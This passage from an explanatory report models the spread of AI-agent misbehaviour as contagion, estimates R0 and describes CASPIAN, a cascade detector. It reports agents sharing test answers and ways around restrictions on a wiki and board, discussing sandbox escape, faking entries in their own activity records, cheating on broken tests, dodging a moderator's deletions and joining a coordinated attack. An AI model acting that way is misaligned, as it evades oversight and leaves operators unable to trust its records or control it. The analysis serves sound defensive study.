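Other behaviours spread much less on the same board. Agents shared a method of faking entries in their own activity records, which appeared in about 7% of the transcripts. Only about 19 agents adopted a system of signed messages. Each behaviour in this population therefore had its own R0.

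An analyst who knew only that three personal mailboxes appeared on the board within about half a day might well infer that the idea had spread from each agent to the next, but the second mailbox was probably invented independently. An agent created the first on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that.

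Even with transcripts, the reconstruction is imperfect. Wijk and colleagues had to use copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and they found several errors in the copies' work.

### The wiki posts and Moltbook

OpenAI's agents also left messages on DSEWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks. The messages included test answers and ways around restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits by agents.

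According to a timeline on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the first posts appeared on 24 May. Activity stayed modest until 16 June, when agents began making about 13,000 edits in a week, and it stopped on 22 June. This looks like an outbreak that crossed a threshold and then collapsed, but OpenAI may instead have started a large batch of agents on 16 June and shut it down six days later, as Willison presumes.

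Some agents read the wiki as well as writing to it. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents noticed and made backup copies under names at the end of the alphabet. This shows that agents were in contact, but no public record shows which agents read a trick on the wiki and then used it.

It is also unclear how so many agents found such an obscure site. Wu and colleagues point out that the information may already have been on the public web, so the agents needn't have had a hidden channel. Later findings make independent discovery more plausible. A second article in Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits on a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, and Reuters lists hobbyist sites and personal pages. Agents that would use almost any page they could write to didn't need to learn the habit from one another. This doesn't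 explain why posts were concentrated on DSEWiki, which could be due to contact between agents or a search engine that gave them all the same result.

The evidence for a cascade on Moltbook is even weaker, because Papadopoulos and colleagues found no clear sign that self-spreading messages got beyond their first recipients.

### Why clustering can't settle the question

A shared cause can make failures cluster just as contagion does. Suppose agents work in teams, and 10% of the teams have a broken test. Each agent in those teams has a 60% chance of cheating, each agent in the other teams has a 2% chance, and no agent sees another's work. If you pick two teammates at random, the second has cheated in 47% of cases where the first has, and in 4.5% of cases where the first hasn't. This tenfold difference arises without any transmission, and it is close to the contrast in Vaid's networks between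 agents with a cheating neighbour (44%) and the rest (2%).

Timing doesn't help much in telling whether the cheating spread between agents or had a shared cause, because agents reach the broken test at different moments and the cheats would appear one after another either way. Controlling for the task helps only if the analyst knows about every shared cause, including those that come from the model's training.

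Randomised exposure avoids this problem. The analyst shows a teammate's cheat to a random half of the agents and hides it from the rest. On average, both halves contain the same share of broken tests, trained habits and anything else the analyst hasn't thought of, so a difference in cheating must come from the exposure. In the invented example, both halves would cheat 7.8% of the time. In Vaid's randomised experiments the rates differed, so those experiments are better evidence of copying than anything from the real incidents.

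Hiding a message from an agent works less well when a third agent can repeat it. An operator can then randomise whole groups instead. If OpenAI had divided its agents at random among ten separate repositories, a common cause would have produced attacks at about the same rate in most of them, whereas a rare discovery that spread by contact would have spread through only one or two. The division would also have limited the damage.

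Operators sometimes get something close to randomisation without running an experiment. OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and those that reached the board during the attack joined the attack very quickly. Their arrival times depended largely on the launch schedule rather than on their own inclinations. This supports the view that participation spread from agent to agent, provided that the later batches didn't differ from the earlier ones in model or computing budget.

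### Estimating R0 during an outbreak

The number that an operator sees first is the growth rate, r. It isn't enough to give R0, because the same growth can come from agents that spread the failure fast for a short time or slowly for a long time. The missing quantity is the interval T between an agent's compromise and the compromise of each agent it infects. In a young outbreak,

R0 = 1/E[e^(−rT)]

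where E is the average over intervals. In the two-state model this comes to 1 + r/g. If agents also go through a hidden phase that they leave at rate σ, and during which they don't spread the failure, it is (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/g).

All four outbreaks in the next table grow at 0.3 per hour, as in the running example:

| Mean hidden phase | Mean time spreading the failure | R0 | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|
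| None | 1 hour | 1.3 | 23% |
| None | 10 hours | 4 | 75% |
| 10 hours | 10 hours | 16 | 94% |
| None | 100 hours | 31 | 97% |

The last column is also the share of transmissions an operator would have to block to end the outbreak. A mediocre filter could block enough in the first case, but almost nothing could in the last. The curves separate too late to help an operator tell the cases apart. When 10,000 of a million agents are compromised, the first outbreak is growing at 0.287 per hour and the last at 0.297, a difference no operator could reliably measure in a live system.

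So an analyst has to trace cases. For each compromised agent, the logs should record which messages and files it read beforehand and who wrote them. If it read several bad ones, the analyst can attribute a share of the compromise to each writer. Tracing gives both the intervals and the number of successors each agent had.

While an outbreak is growing, the average traced interval is too short, and the R0 estimated from it is too low. Most compromised agents are recent cases, so most traceable links are short. In the running example, the true mean interval is ten hours, but the traced intervals average only 2.5. An analyst who used 2.5 hours would get an R0 of 1.75 and expect the outbreak to settle with 43% of agents compromised instead of 75%. If growth is steady, weighting each traced interval by e^(rT), where r is the growth rate and T is the interval's length, corrects this, but a few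 long intervals then dominate the result.

Counting successors can also mislead. Every compromised agent except the first has one source, so the average number of successors over all cases so far is just under one, whatever R0 is. To correct for this, the estimate must allow for the time each agent has had to compromise others. In the running example, an agent compromised five hours ago has produced on average 39% of its eventual successors, or 1 − e^(−0.5). Dividing the number of successors by the sum of these shares over all cases removes the bias, as long as most agents are still susceptible. Later cases have had less time to produce successors, which is one reason to give more weight to the early cases in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

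Chains can also end for reasons other than recovery. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on OpenAI's board stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Activity had therefore dropped well before Hugging Face locked out the rest. Counting those exits as recoveries would make the agents seem to abandon attacks quickly. It is better to count each agent's successors up to the moment it stopped and treat what it would have done next as unknown.

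The board's early growth shows the risk of using the formula mechanically, because its growth curve can't be turned into an R0. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, so the number had doubled about every half hour. At that pace, about 2,800 would have posted after six hours, but only 76 had. Growth probably slowed because the first burst came from agents that were already stuck and looking through the repository. Once they had all found the board, further growth would have depended on how fast other agents got stuck and when OpenAI launched new ones.

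Changes in detection can also distort the measured growth rate, r. If a monitor always catches half of the cases, r is unaffected, although an R0 of 4 would be measured as 2 by tracing. But if everyone looks harder after the first alarm and the share of cases they catch doubles over ten hours, an r of 0.3 per hour will appear to be 0.37.

Estimates of R0 from a small number of cases also vary by chance. If the true R0 is 4 and the successors of 20 early cases are all known, the 95% range for the estimate is roughly 2 to 6 in the two-state model. If a few agents do most of the spreading, as in the earlier example with a dispersion of 0.2, the range is about zero to 8. An early estimate can show that an outbreak is serious, but not precisely how much cleaning will end it.

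### Slower recovery as a warning sign

A population approaching a threshold may behave differently even before an outbreak, when there is nothing yet to trace. Near a bifurcation, the rate at which the population returns to its resting level approaches zero, so small disturbances take longer to fade. This is called critical slowing down.

Suppose one fault per hour arises somewhere in the population, b is 0.4 per hour, and the removal rate g slowly falls towards it, perhaps because the security team has too much to do. A disturbance then shrinks to 37% of its size in a time of 1/(g − b):

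| g per hour | R0 | Recovery time | Average number compromised | Standard deviation | Correlation between one day's count and the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.5 hours | 2.5 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 10 hours | 10 | 7 | 0.09 |
| 0.44 | 0.91 | 25 hours | 25 | 17 | 0.38 |
| 0.42 | 0.95 | 50 hours | 50 | 32 | 0.62 |

The number of compromised agents rises as well, but an operator can't identify the cause from that number alone. A count of 25 could also mean ten faults an hour in a population with an R0 of 0.5. The operator can distinguish the two cases by recovery time, which would be 2.5 hours in that case and 25 hours in the other. Extra faults call for better protection at the source, while slow recovery means that the population is close to sustaining an outbreak by itself.

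Recovery also slows before a fold. In the earlier model of complex contagion (b = 0.4, g = 0.075), the low resting level disappears when outside attacks reach about 0.0045 per agent per hour. At 0.002, about 3% of agents are compromised and recovery takes 19 hours. At 0.004, about 8% are compromised and recovery takes 46 hours, and at 0.0044, about 11% are compromised and recovery takes 125 hours. From 0.004 to 0.0044, the compromised share rises only modestly, but the recovery time almost triples.

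An operator could measure recovery directly, without waiting for a disturbance, by planting a harmless phrase in a few agents' notes and timing how long it takes to disappear. This assumes the phrase would spread and fade much as a real failure would, which is a large assumption given how differently behaviours fared on OpenAI's board.

These signs only work if the population drifts slowly towards the threshold, so they give no warning of a sudden shock. In the complex-contagion model without outside attacks, compromising 30% of the agents at once pushes the population past its tipping point, even though every earlier small disturbance faded in the usual 13 hours. The jump on 11 July was also sudden, since it followed a single discovery.

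Short records also make the correlation hard to estimate. With two weeks of daily counts, the estimate for a true correlation of 0.38 could easily fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.9, a range that covers every row of the table. Hourly counts add little, because successive hours are nearly the same observation when recovery takes days. The record for OpenAI's second board was even shorter, with less than three days between the first message and the attack.

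Changes of model may be the most serious obstacle to predicting a cascade. In Wu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out inherited harmful tasks more than twice as often as GLM-5.3-Flash. If R0 is proportional to that rate, switching from GLM to DeepSeek would immediately raise a population's R0 from 0.6 to almost 1.3, and records from before the switch would contain no warning of it. False alarms are also likely, because new workloads and daily rhythms raise the variance without bringing a threshold closer.

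### CASPIAN, a detector for cascades under way

In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) instead look for changes in how agents influence one another. After every turn, their system estimates how much each agent's activity helps predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It makes separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tool outputs and executed actions, then combines them in one matrix.

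From this matrix it calculates the two largest singular values, which measure the strength of the main pattern of influence and of the next strongest. The system enters a watch state when their total grows, the first one grows, and the second gains on the first. The idea is that ordinary teamwork can raise influence for a while, but in a cascade separate patterns of influence become linked and reinforce one another. The system declares an abrupt cascade only if, in addition, there is a path through the network without a weak link and either the balance between the two values changes suddenly or influence is spread over several channels. It has a separate category for gradual cascades, which build up over many turns, and it identifies the agents where the influence started and where it grew most.

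Venkatesh and colleagues report that CASPIAN detected cascades earlier and more accurately than content filters, language-model judges and detectors based on communication graphs. It needed no examples of attacks for training and added less than 1% to the running time. These results are encouraging because a filter that checks one message at a time can miss a failure in which every message looks reasonable.

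But the method doesn't distinguish contagion from a common cause. If two agents hit the same broken test an hour apart, the first one's behaviour predicts the second's, even though neither influenced the other. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge using "causal" in this predictive sense. The singular values aren't an estimate of R0 either. For the earlier hub that writes to 99 agents and reads from none, the largest singular value is positive even though the largest eigenvalue is zero.

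The bigger difficulty for an incident like the one in July is that CASPIAN starts from a map of which agents can influence which. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated from one another, so that map would have had no links. To include the board, someone would first have had to recognise the package repository as a channel between agents. The internal team that noticed the board in late May, six weeks before the attack, had the information needed to add it.
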